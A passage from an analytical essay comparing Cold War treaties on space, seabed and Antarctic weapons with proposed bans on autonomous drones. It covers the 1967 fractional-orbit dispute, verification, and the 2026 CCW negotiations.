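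*Nature*'s press notice, *A method for detecting nuclear weapons in space* (2026), describes this as a modelling study. Danagoulian did not consider shielding around the bomb, which a state trying to cheat would have good reason to add. The method would also work less well at altitudes where energetic protons are scarcer. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert interviewed by Scientific American, thinks it could work in theory but warns that shadowing a satellite so closely for a week could have political repercussions. Danagoulian answers that satellites have come within 4 to 12 kilometres of foreign ones several times without causing a serious crisis. Meduza points out that the suspect satellite could also move away. The experts in Geneva doubted that any single method would be enough.

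Despite these difficulties, the method relies on a physical property of the weapon. A thermonuclear bomb of the kind Danagoulian models contains a large mass of uranium, which reacts to protons regardless of what the owner says about the satellite.

### The same drone with and without approval

An autonomous weapon has no equivalent of the uranium. The loitering munition discussed earlier has a setting that removes the approval step. In one mode its software sends the operator a picture of a possible target and waits, and in the other the drone attacks without waiting. The airframe, camera, computer and explosive can be identical, and the drone can keep its radio in both modes. The only necessary difference is whether the program waits for a message. A technician could change that setting before a mission and change it back before anyone examined the drone.

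Satellite images can show where a country builds its drones, how many launchers it has and where its troops practise. A very large number of drones with few operators would suggest that the drones relied heavily on software. But the software might only be flying them while people approved each strike. Michael Gleason of the Aerospace Corporation, in a study of how to verify arms control in space, notes that remote sensing may not be able to check limits on things hidden underground or in buildings. Software is harder to check, since even an inspector standing beside a drone could not see whether it was set to strike without human approval.

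Captured weapons reveal more, because engineers can identify the processor and, if the memory has survived and they can get past any encryption, study the software. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, used a commercial Nvidia computing module and could search for and select targets by itself. Such an examination provides good evidence of what a weapon can do but much weaker evidence of whether a person chose the target on a particular flight, and the CCW definition depends on both. The next batch of drones may also run different software. For a preemptive ban, the evidence usually comes too late, because an enemy captures a weapon only after its owner has fielded it.

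A weapon's behaviour in battle is also ambiguous. If a drone strikes after jamming has cut its radio link, the strike does not show whether a person or software chose the target. A drone that sends no radio signal may still have a human pilot, because many drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the operator. A very fast reaction suggests that software made the decision, but a programmer could hide this by adding a delay of a few seconds.

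The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack remains unresolved for this kind of reason. In 2021 a United Nations panel investigating the war in Libya reported that one side had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had selected a target without human help, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to order the attack.

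Intercepted communications would be less useful here than they were for monitoring Soviet rockets. The message approving a strike can be very short, and armies have good reason to encrypt it. Even an eavesdropper who could read it couldn't tell whether the approval came from an officer who had studied the picture for a minute or from a program that approves every request.

### What a violator would have to do differently

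Negotiators sometimes ban only what they can detect. Gleason gives the example of the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests. The United States and Britain had wanted 20 inspections a year, largely because underground tests could look like earthquakes on their instruments, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. The governments eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, after final negotiations that took ten days.

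Gleason suggests a related approach for space: restricting dangerous behaviour instead of trying to identify and count weapons. Many satellites have both civilian and military uses, and any satellite that can manoeuvre could in principle ram another. During talks in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, partly because of its robotic arm. One proposal avoided the problem by forbidding any country's satellite to touch another country's satellite or change its orbit. Other governments would have a fair chance of seeing a breach.

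The approach is less promising for autonomous weapons. Outsiders can often see an attack, but they usually can't see whether a person approved it. A treaty could instead limit what outsiders can see, such as the number of armed drones or the areas where armies may use them. Those limits might be worthwhile, but they would also apply to drones under full human control. A government could also let inspectors examine its software and mission records, though states tend to resist inspections of technology they use widely. Without such access, outsiders may have to rely on someone inside the programme to tell them, as Moscow did with the cable in the Sea of Okhotsk.

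The Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* observes that nobody can verify intentions, but that an observer may be able to infer them from patterns of activity. A Soviet orbital bombing force would have produced a distinctive pattern, with repeated tests of payloads returning from orbit and then many launches to put the weapons in place. The warhead in a satellite was as hidden in 1966 as a drone's software is now, but Washington could accept that because it expected to see the programme behind a serious violation. A country preparing to let drones choose their own targets would also be visibly active. It would build drones and hold exercises, and it might train its software in data centres large enough to spot from orbit. But a country that intended to keep a person in charge of every strike could do the same things, so outsiders could not tell from them whether a country intended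 to break a ban on autonomous weapons.

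## What act would break the ban?

Even an outsider who could see everything a rival did would have to know which moment counted as the breach. The treaties define that moment mainly through their verbs. In the text published by the U.S. Department of State, the Outer Space Treaty's rule on nuclear weapons uses the verbs "place in orbit", "install" and "station". Each describes a weapon arriving somewhere and, on an ordinary reading, staying there. "Station" is the catch-all because it applies "in any other manner". For example, it would cover a warhead circling the Sun, which is neither in orbit around the Earth nor on a celestial body.

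The Seabed Treaty's phrase "emplant or emplace" covers both weapons embedded in the ocean floor and weapons placed on top of it. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* points out that the treaty does not mention ships or submarines. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles may therefore pass over a spot where placing a nuclear mine would be unlawful.

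The Antarctic Treaty bans "measures of a military nature" and lists examples, so a state can break it without bringing in a weapon, for instance by holding a military exercise. The drawback is that the same act can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. An air force may fly fuel to a research station to supply researchers, but not to train its crews for polar warfare.

### What a stationing ban leaves alone

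The rules for orbit and the seabed apply only once a weapon arrives there, so a government may still design a nuclear weapon for use in space, build it and store it on land. In November 1967, the United States told all its diplomatic posts by cable that the Outer Space Treaty did not prohibit states from developing space weapons or deploying them "at ground installations".

Drawing the line so late was attractive because neither superpower had to open its laboratories or factories to the other. In *Space and Verification*, a study for the Eisenhower Center for Space and Defense Studies, Ambassador Roger Harrison calls research and development "inherently ambiguous" and adds that no responsible government has proposed banning it in space. The drawback is that a state can lawfully prepare right up to the last step.

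The seabed rule applies at a slightly earlier stage than the orbital one, because it also bans empty launchers built for nuclear weapons. The orbital rule would allow an empty bombardment satellite. Spurgeon Keeny, who worked on the National Security Council staff, wrote in 1967 that even a Soviet system built to circle the Earth repeatedly would break the treaty only if it contained a nuclear weapon.

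### Nuclear interceptors in orbit

The first dispute over the wording began before the treaty was in force. *New Missile Killers*, a New York Times story reprinted in New Zealand's The Press on 1 June 1967, reported that the Pentagon was seriously considering space-based missile defences. Charles Herzfeld, who had just left as head of the Pentagon's research agency, had told Congress about Bambi, an earlier project whose satellites would have found and destroyed enemy missiles soon after launch, while they were still moving slowly. The Pentagon had dropped Bambi in 1964 as "much too costly", but Herzfeld thought it would soon be time to reconsider the idea. Unnamed Pentagon sources told the Times that such a system would not violate the new treaty, because it would be "wholly defensive".

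The reprinted story doesn't mention nuclear warheads, but within a week the State Department was considering interceptors that carried them. The Space Review cites an internal memo of 7 June in which Leonard Meeker, the department's legal adviser, concluded that these interceptors would violate the treaty. They would keep nuclear weapons in orbit permanently, and nobody could tell whether those weapons were defensive or offensive.

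Meeker's reading fits the text, which contains no exception for defence. It also fits the drafting history, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted the 1963 UN resolution to allow this kind of interceptor. Because Article IV names nuclear weapons separately, a government cannot avoid the ban by arguing that a small nuclear warhead meant to destroy missiles in empty space is not a "weapon of mass destruction".

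Two alternatives remained lawful. One was a non-nuclear interceptor in orbit. An earlier American policy paper, published by the Office of the Historian, had favoured keeping open the option of non-nuclear weapons in orbit against missiles and satellites. The other was a nuclear interceptor on the ground, such as the Spartan missile, part of the defence system that McNamara announced in September 1967. Spartan would have exploded its nuclear warhead about 560 kilometres up, but it was lawful because it stayed in a launcher on Earth until an attack came. The treaty would have banned stationing an identical warhead in orbit for the same purpose.

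### The weapon that stopped short of an orbit

The Soviet tests that McNamara made public on 3 November 1967 were harder to classify. A fractional orbital weapon would enter an orbit about 100 miles (160 kilometres) up, far below the peak of an ordinary intercontinental missile's flight, then fire a rocket to slow itself and drop onto its target. It could pass beneath the coverage of some American radars, and it could also approach from the south, which they did not cover. Defenders could not work out where it would land until the braking rocket fired, roughly three minutes before impact.

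McNamara thought the Soviet fractional-orbit weapon was a poor one because it carried a smaller payload than an ordinary missile and was much less accurate. He guessed that the Soviet Union wanted it for surprise attacks on bomber bases. He said it did not violate the treaty, because the Soviets had agreed not to put warheads into "full orbit" and this weapon used only a fractional orbit.

Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's space council, objected the next day. He wrote that Article IV contains nothing about a full orbit, and that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if it is brought down early. Welsh accepted that a test without a warhead was lawful, so he disagreed with McNamara only about a live weapon.

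Welsh was right about the physics. The weapon was meant to reach orbital speed and then come down on purpose, which blurred the seemingly clear line between objects that keep circling and objects that come down. Keeny replied that Welsh's point was interesting but missed the treaty's purpose. The drafters had wanted to stop governments from keeping nuclear weapons overhead in peacetime for terror or blackmail. They had deliberately avoided the question of missiles that might pass through space, and Keeny thought the fractional system belonged with those. Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the United Nations, had given some support to this view when he testified to the Senate in March 1967. He explained that an "object" in Article IV "means satellites", as quoted in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

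The cable of 10 November set out the official position. It gave two main reasons why the tests were lawful:

- There was no evidence that any of the test vehicles had carried a nuclear weapon, and the treaty did not forbid testing something that could carry one.
- The weapon was based on land and worked essentially like an intercontinental missile, whereas a true orbital bombardment system would keep weapons in space for longer periods.

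The cable went further than necessary by stating that even a test with a live nuclear warhead would be lawful, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. Some State Department officials had argued that nothing in the treaty limited the ban to full orbits, but the administration overruled them.

Policy probably influenced this reading as much as the text did. According to The Space Review, the administration needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered far more important. A later essay in the magazine adds that the reading protected American weapons, including Spartan and a nuclear-armed Thor anti-satellite rocket. That benefit seems smaller than the essay suggests, because neither weapon had to enter orbit to reach its target or needed an exception for partial orbits.

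Keeny also immediately saw a problem with the full-orbit rule. The Soviet missile could clearly complete more than one orbit. At the altitude of the tests, an orbit took about 88 minutes, so a live warhead could become unlawful if its braking rocket fired slightly late. A reporter put a similar case to McNamara, who agreed that the Soviets could let the weapon complete an orbit before bringing it down. He thought this unlikely, because it would break the treaty, give the United States extra warning and expose the weapon to attack. Keeny advised his colleagues to play down the distinction until they had worked out what to do about a longer flight.

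The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers for the system from 1968. Buono's *The Province of All Mankind* records that the Soviets gave up the programme within twenty years without ever orbiting a warhead. The American reading has outlasted the programme. When President Putin presented a new missile in 2018 that seemed able to attack by the same southern route, the State Department accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty but made no complaint under the Outer Space Treaty.

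All the officials in this dispute agreed about what had happened in the sky, but they disagreed about at what point a flight would become a violation. American sensors would have detected the launch in any case.

### A hypothetical force of 1,000 drones

An army can change what an AI weapon is allowed to do without launching or installing any hardware. It might send out a software update that adds a new ability, change a setting that has kept an existing ability switched off, or permit its crews to use a mode they already have. The human in the loop would then at best be "on the loop", in the Arms Control Association's terms, able to stop an attack but no longer needed to start one.

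A hypothetical army has 1,000 loitering munitions (the numbers here are illustrative). The drones are already with their units, and their software can find and follow vehicles. Each one needs an operator's approval before it attacks, and a general decides to drop that requirement. The table compares this change with the steps that a state with warheads and rockets would take to put a nuclear warhead in orbit.

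| | Warhead in orbit | Approval switched off on 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Crews fit a warhead to a spacecraft, mount it on a rocket and launch it | Technicians change one setting, or crews receive permission to change it |
| New equipment | A spacecraft that can carry the warhead and bring it down on a target | None |
| Time needed | Probably years for a reliable force, days or weeks to prepare one launch, minutes to reach orbit | Minutes over a data link, or about eight hours by hand |
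| What others could notice beforehand | Test flights and work at the launch site | Possibly nothing |
| What others could notice at the time | The launch and a new object in orbit, though not the warhead itself | Perhaps some extra radio traffic |
| How to undo it | Bring the spacecraft down while other states track it | Change the setting back |

The eight-hour estimate is based on 20 technicians each spending ten minutes on each of 50 drones, which takes 500 minutes. If the general only has to give permission, the change takes as long as the crews need to read the order, and nothing inside the drones changes.

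The first outward sign might be the pace of the attacks. Suppose the army has 100 operators, and each needs a minute to approve a target. They would need at least ten minutes to approve 1,000 strikes. An enemy who knew this and counted 600 strikes in one minute would have good reason to think that software was choosing the targets. But the inference fails if one approval can cover a whole convoy, and the enemy could draw it only after the drones had begun hitting targets.

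The contrast is weaker for a country that already has fractional orbital missiles in silos. Like the drones, the Soviet launchers needed only an order to do what their owner had so far refrained from doing. But following that order would have meant firing a large rocket, which American radars were built to detect. An order to switch off approval on the drones might produce no signal detectable outside the army.

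### Where could a treaty draw the line?

A treaty on AI could name a specific event, as the space and seabed treaties did. The earliest candidate is training, when engineers use many examples to adjust a program until it does what they want. A rule at this stage would apply before any weapon existed. But it would cover the 1,000 drones even while they wait for approval, because software that marks a tank for an operator has to recognise tanks just as well as software that attacks them. It could also miss a company that trained a program to recognise vehicles for civilian customers and later sold it to an army.

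Testing is a more promising act to ban, and arms control has used this approach before. Many weapons can destroy aircraft, missiles and satellites. Harrison explains that negotiators have told them apart by how states test them, assuming that no country will rely on a weapon it has never tried in its intended role. An army that sent drones over a firing range to pick and attack their own targets would break a ban on testing attacks without human approval. But it could run the trials in simulation, or have operators approve every strike while the software recorded what it would have attacked. After a few thousand such records, the army would know a good deal about how the drones would behave alone. A ban on testing anti-satellite weapons has a similar loophole, since a state could test a weapon designed to collide with satellites by flying it close to a target and deliberately missing.

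A treaty that banned certification, the formal decision that a weapon is fit for service, could tie a breach to a dated and signed decision, which it otherwise could not do. A government that follows its own procedures could not break such a ban by accident. However, certification is internal, so other states would learn of it only if the government published it, and a government without a certification procedure would have nothing to publish. Officials could also certify the drones with the approval requirement switched on and let commanders waive it later.

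Fielding, the delivery of a weapon to the units that will use it, is the closest match to stationing. If the treaty banned fielding drones that contain the unapproved mode, the 1,000 drones would break it on reaching their units, before anyone had switched the mode on. That would give other states some time to object. The rule would also cover drones whose owners always insist on approval and, unless the treaty exempted them, the automatic ship defences that navies have had for decades. If the army instead delivered the drones without the mode and added it by a later update, the breach would come with the update, and outsiders would learn nothing from the delivery. Negotiators could try to make adding the mode more work by requiring approval to depend on a separate part inside each drone. Removing the need for approval would then take 1,000 small repairs, though an army could still make the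 replacement parts in advance and store them.

The last possible threshold is use. A ban on attacks without human approval would not restrict the drones, their software or their training, and would be broken only when a machine chose a target and struck it without that approval. This would avoid most of the overreach of the earlier thresholds, but it would prevent nothing until the fighting had started, and the evidence would be disputed, as it usually is after drone strikes.

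It would also be a different sort of rule. Harrison notes that arms control limits what states do in peacetime, and that once war begins, only agreements written for war, such as the Geneva Conventions, still apply. US officials relied on a similar distinction in 1967, when they excused the fractional orbital system partly because it would presumably carry nuclear weapons only in wartime. The same reasoning would excuse the drones, since their owner could insist on approval in peacetime and drop it when an enemy began jamming the radio links. A ban copied from the stationing treaties would permit all 1,000 drones until then, and would stop applying at about the time a commander wanted to switch approval off.

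## Who is already there, and what would they give up?

A commander who keeps losing drones to jamming has a strong reason to let them choose their own targets. When governments banned weapons from Antarctica, orbit and the deep seabed, few of the people already there needed weapons so urgently, and nearly all could carry on with what they were doing.

### Three nearly empty places

In 1959 Antarctica had a few dozen research stations, many of them built for the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month scientific programme that began in July 1957. The treaty's twelve signatories were the countries that had worked there during the programme. Soldiers and sailors were there too. The US Navy, for example, carried most of the American stations' supplies. But no government kept a force on the continent that could have held it in a war.

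Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway all claimed parts of Antarctica, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British men who were landing at Hope Bay to rebuild a base. Yet each year from 1949, Argentina, Britain and Chile told one another that they saw no need to send warships south of 60 degrees south, apart from routine visits. Under the treaty the claimants gave up the option of fighting for their claims but kept the claims, because Article IV provides that no state renounces a claim by signing.

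The United States had made no claim in Antarctica, but its officials still worried about what the ban might lead to. The historian Ryan Musto found in *Cold Calculations* (2018) that they saw Antarctica as a special case and that the Pentagon did not want the treaty to become a precedent for space. Defence officials apparently had little use for weapons on a frozen continent far from any target, but the Air Force was already studying what it might do with weapons in orbit. The Antarctic Treaty nevertheless became a precedent for the Outer Space Treaty.

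When the UN General Assembly called for a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit in October 1963, only the United States and the Soviet Union had launched satellites on their own rockets. France became the third country to do so in 1965. The Americans and the Soviets both relied on spy satellites, and the CIA feared that Moscow would try to attach a ban on these to any agreement about orbital bombs. But by the summer of 1963 the Soviet government had stopped objecting to them, partly because its own had become so useful. Buono, in *The Province of All Mankind*, considers this tacit consent the Americans' biggest gain. Both countries could keep their spy satellites while giving up a weapon that neither had put in orbit.

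Nobody had nuclear installations on the deep seabed in 1971. Companies had laid telephone cables and navies had installed listening devices to track submarines, but the Seabed Treaty restricted neither. The ban didn't need every nuclear power to join. China stayed out until 1991 and France has never signed, yet neither is known to have put a nuclear weapon on the ocean floor.

### Missiles already did the job

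The superpowers could accept these bans because they had substitutes. By the end of 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles in silos and another 656 aboard submarines. Warheads in orbit would have threatened the same cities and bases at a higher cost. A launcher on the seabed would have been much like a submarine's missile tube, except that it couldn't move, so an enemy who found it would know where to aim from then on.

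In September 1962, Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future, though he had little doubt that either side could do it.

Some people saw a use for orbital weapons beyond adding more warheads. The economist Thomas Schelling thought a few of them might make the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, less confident of getting away with a surprise attack. Frank Bristow of the Los Angeles Times argued that a weapon safe from surprise attack would give Americans time to check an alarm before firing. Both arguments were sensible, but missile submarines offered much the same protection, and the United States had 41 of them by 1967.

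Political leaders decided that they could do without orbital weapons, but their armed services took the idea seriously. Sceptics, at the time and since, have dismissed the space ban as an easy one because neither side was inclined to build the weapon it prohibited. They are roughly right about the leaders and wrong about the services. Buono gives evidence for the sceptics' view, including a 1958 report in which President Eisenhower's science advisers scoffed at satellite bombers, but he also documents the military's interest. The Rand Corporation, a government-funded think tank, worked on the idea for two years from 1958, and the Air Force commissioned studies with titles such as "Strategic Orbital System". When two Air Force generals pressed for research on orbital bombing in 1958, the deputy defense secretary, Donald Quarles, forbade the service to include it in its plans. In 1962 the Joint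 Chiefs of Staff still thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines. From March 1961 Soviet engineers worked on three designs for a fractional orbital weapon. The leaders could overrule their generals fairly easily because the generals already had another way to hit the same targets.

### Who occupies AI

Twelve governments could speak for nearly everyone in Antarctica, but no comparable group could speak for the users of AI. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and many businesses depend on the leading models for tasks such as writing software and answering customers. A ban on a general capability would take something away from all of them, though most have nothing to do with war.

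Many of them also hold copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No government could recall these copies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Such models can spread quickly. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and others built it into their own services within days or weeks (Dodge and Hochberg, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026).

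A government has more control over a model that stays on its developer's computers. Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its most recent models from public release. Anthropic's models are on sale again, but the episode shows that officials can get a model withdrawn when its developer is subject to their laws. They could not have withdrawn a model that people in a hundred countries had already downloaded.

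Armed forces are also among those already using AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, AI software made by Palantir, to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, as The Next Web noted in June. If so, US forces were already using a family of models that civilians use for office work.

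It is less clear how many weapons already choose their own targets. Deen (2026) writes in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that autonomous weapons, particularly drones, are increasingly being deployed in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), is more cautious, citing activists who believe that armed forces have used drones able to strike independently in a few instances, but not yet on a large scale. The two accounts probably differ partly because people use "autonomous" loosely for drones that still have a pilot. The Associated Press account fits better with how little anyone has been able to confirm about individual attacks.

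If it is right, autonomous weapons today are a little like orbital bombs in the early 1960s, which engineers could build but governments had not deployed as a force. But armies expect to gain more from autonomous weapons. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit that had needed eight or nine drones to hit a target might need only one or two.

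Most of that gain comes from software that guides a drone to a target its operator has already picked. The definitions discussed earlier would allow this software, so a carefully drafted ban would let Ukraine keep it. But an army that has gained this much by automating the last stretch of a flight will want to know what it could gain by automating the search for targets too. No general in 1967 had combat results like these for orbital bombs.

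### Why AI has no "elsewhere"

A missile in a silo in Montana threatened Moscow about as well as one in orbit would have, so the United States could keep its missiles out of orbit without losing the threat. An army that used AI in its offices but not in its weapons would still have the technology, but it would give up what AI could do in combat.

It would also struggle to keep the two apart. Dodge and Hochberg note that one model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email campaign and help design a protein on the same day, without any change an inspector could find in an inventory. Their essay's footnote credits the section containing this example largely to Claude, with editing by the two writers. The same applies to military work. A ministry could use a single model for payroll and for sorting drone footage, on the same computers and under the same contract. A rule barring AI from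 the second job would have to govern what people ask the model to do, since the ministry would already have the model.

A ban limited to autonomous attack would require giving up much less. Civilians could keep every model they have, and armies could keep software for navigation, logistics and intelligence. Armies could also replace the banned weapon with a drone whose operator approves each strike. This works well when the operator has a reliable link and time to look at the picture. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link. A fibre-optic cable solves that problem, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

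How much a military would give up under such a ban would therefore depend on where it fights. A navy watching for smugglers could require human approval with little effect on its work, while an infantry brigade under heavy jamming might lose many of its strikes.

### How the leading military powers have responded

The United States and Russia have resisted even mild steps towards international rules. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 166 to 5, with five abstentions, for a resolution that encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States, which had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, also voted against a companion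 text on AI in nuclear command.

The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Nothing in the text would have taken a weapon or a model away from anyone, so the objection was to where the talks might lead. The Pentagon had a similar worry about the Antarctic Treaty in the 1950s, but the United States signed it anyway. This time American officials refused even to join the discussion, held in Geneva in June 2026, where Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measure, as Klare reports. Other participants considered options ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people, but agreed on none.

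Most governments want to go further. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a General Assembly vote in autumn 2026. The count doesn't measure what those states would give up. A government with no plans for such weapons gives up about as little by voting in favour as a landlocked country did under the Seabed Treaty.

The CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was a harder test because a single state can block a decision there. Nearly 130 countries had agreed on the definition in September, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) had described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiating a binding protocol, a treaty attached to the main convention, with a deadline of 2028. A dozen states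 would have preferred to finish within a year.

The table shows the wording through the week as Løvold describes it. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but the final wording he gives matches the news reports.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What supporters of a treaty had lost |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing |
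| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a protocol or an "instrument" | Agreement on any of the main terms |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mostly restates existing law | A clear promise of new rules |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The promise of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
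| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions |

"Elaborate" is weaker because it commits governments to work on a document but not to negotiate a treaty. Løvold reports talk among delegates in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Jurist, a legal news site, explains that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, at which point any one of them can refuse.

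Earlier that week, in a video message quoted by Deen, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared from the text in the last hours. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting, still called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate.

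### The two sides' arguments

Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Those laws rely on someone to judge whether a target is military and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. If software picks the target hours after a person launches the weapon, it may be unclear who made that judgement or who should answer for a mistake. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

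They also argue that faster targeting leaves less time for human judgement, as participants at the June meeting warned. Newsweek reports that one American strike in Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir denies there is any evidence against its software. Even if the accounts are right, a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't have covered Maven, because it helps people choose targets. The case is better evidence for rules on how armies use AI in general than for the treaty supporters were seeking in Geneva.

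Russia's main reply is that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. This is true, since a commander who knowingly sends a drone against civilians breaks the law whatever software the drone uses, but existing law does less to settle cases in which the commander did not know what the drone would attack. Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, which comes closer to stating openly what it would give up. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as an opponent alongside Russia and the United States.

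Dodge and Hochberg argue more broadly against any arms control for AI. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would make the United States comply. They also think that China, which they consider behind in advanced models and chips, would gain from anything that slowed the leader down. Their argument is mainly about limits on developing AI and has less force against a rule about one military use, but the concern about cheating still applies. Kennedy could set aside the same fear about the Soviet Union because a few hidden bombs in orbit would have gained it very little. A hidden ability to let thousands of drones attack without approval could decide a battle, so a government today would take a much greater risk by trusting its rival.

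Dodge and Hochberg instead propose that the United States and its allies deny rivals the chips and factory equipment that advanced AI needs. This would keep some countries out without needing their consent. They cite estimates that the advantage could last five to ten years but admit that restricted goods get past current controls. Singapore, for example, charged three men in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips. A Chinese open-weight model only three months behind the best closed ones also suggests that export controls have not kept China far behind. The policy also does not limit the use of autonomous weapons by the United States, its allies or Russia, whose drones can run on ordinary commercial processors.

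Delay probably helps the opponents. Campaigners in the ABC News account want rules before such weapons become too common to regulate easily, and the CCW's member states have now given themselves until the end of 2028 to produce a text. If armies buy autonomous drones in large numbers before then, negotiators will have to ask them to scrap or modify weapons they already own. States have agreed to that before, as in the missile treaty of 1987, but only after years of bargaining and with on-site inspections.

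## Is it the place that matters, or the technology in it?

The history of outer space is a warning about delay. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. In 1978 they began discussing a ban on weapons that attack satellites but could not agree, and another round of talks failed in the late 1980s. Satellites had changed a great deal since 1967 but orbit was still the same place, so comparing the two periods helps to separate the roles of place and technology in the earlier success.

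### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), makes the most developed argument that technology matters. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, and every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian use. Dual use, meaning that a technology has both military and civilian uses, therefore can't by itself explain why some talks succeed and others fail, though people often blame it for the failures. So Vaynman and Volpe divide dual use into two properties that vary from one technology to another.

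Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like or emits, whether engineers develop the military version differently, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how quickly an owner could convert a civilian version to military use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour, and shipyards build it differently. But many military drones look just like civilian ones.

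Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on how many different jobs the technology does and how cheap each extra unit is. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery for many purposes, for example, but civilians need it for little except setting off avalanches safely.

The two properties matter because a government that joins a ban wants enough information to catch cheating without revealing its own secrets. It needs to see more when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and each inspection reveals more secrets when the technology is widespread.

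Suppose a treaty banned armed drones but allowed civilian ones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories, because any of them might be making armed drones in secret. The inspectors would learn where the country could build military drones of every kind, which would help an enemy choose targets in a war. They might also learn trade secrets, such as the design of a power system. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, learns about a country's nuclear material but very little about its tanks or aircraft.

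The victors of the First World War faced this problem in Germany, where many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. They told their inspectors to separate general machinery from machinery meant for war material, but many machines could do both. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery while claiming to do railway work. The inspectors had to keep making surprise visits, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war, but which a country with a choice would probably have refused.

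### Four combinations and 29 episodes

Combining the two properties gives four groups. The table shows how many episodes fall into each.

| Combination | What governments can do | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Watch from outside, or inspect at little risk | 2 | Limits on long-range missiles in the 1970s |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Accept intrusive inspections | 6 | Inspection of nuclear plants under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty |
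| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Watch from outside, or restrict where inspectors go | 16 | Limits on warships in 1922 and 1930 |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses (the "dead zone") | Very little, because they need inspections that they dare not allow | 5 | Failed talks on anti-satellite weapons |

The data cover 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from airships to cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Five technologies (rockets, space technology, drones, firearms and biotechnology) changed so much that each is counted twice, which makes 29 episodes. They rated both properties high or low for each episode, then examined what governments had tried to negotiate, what they had agreed to and what had worried them.

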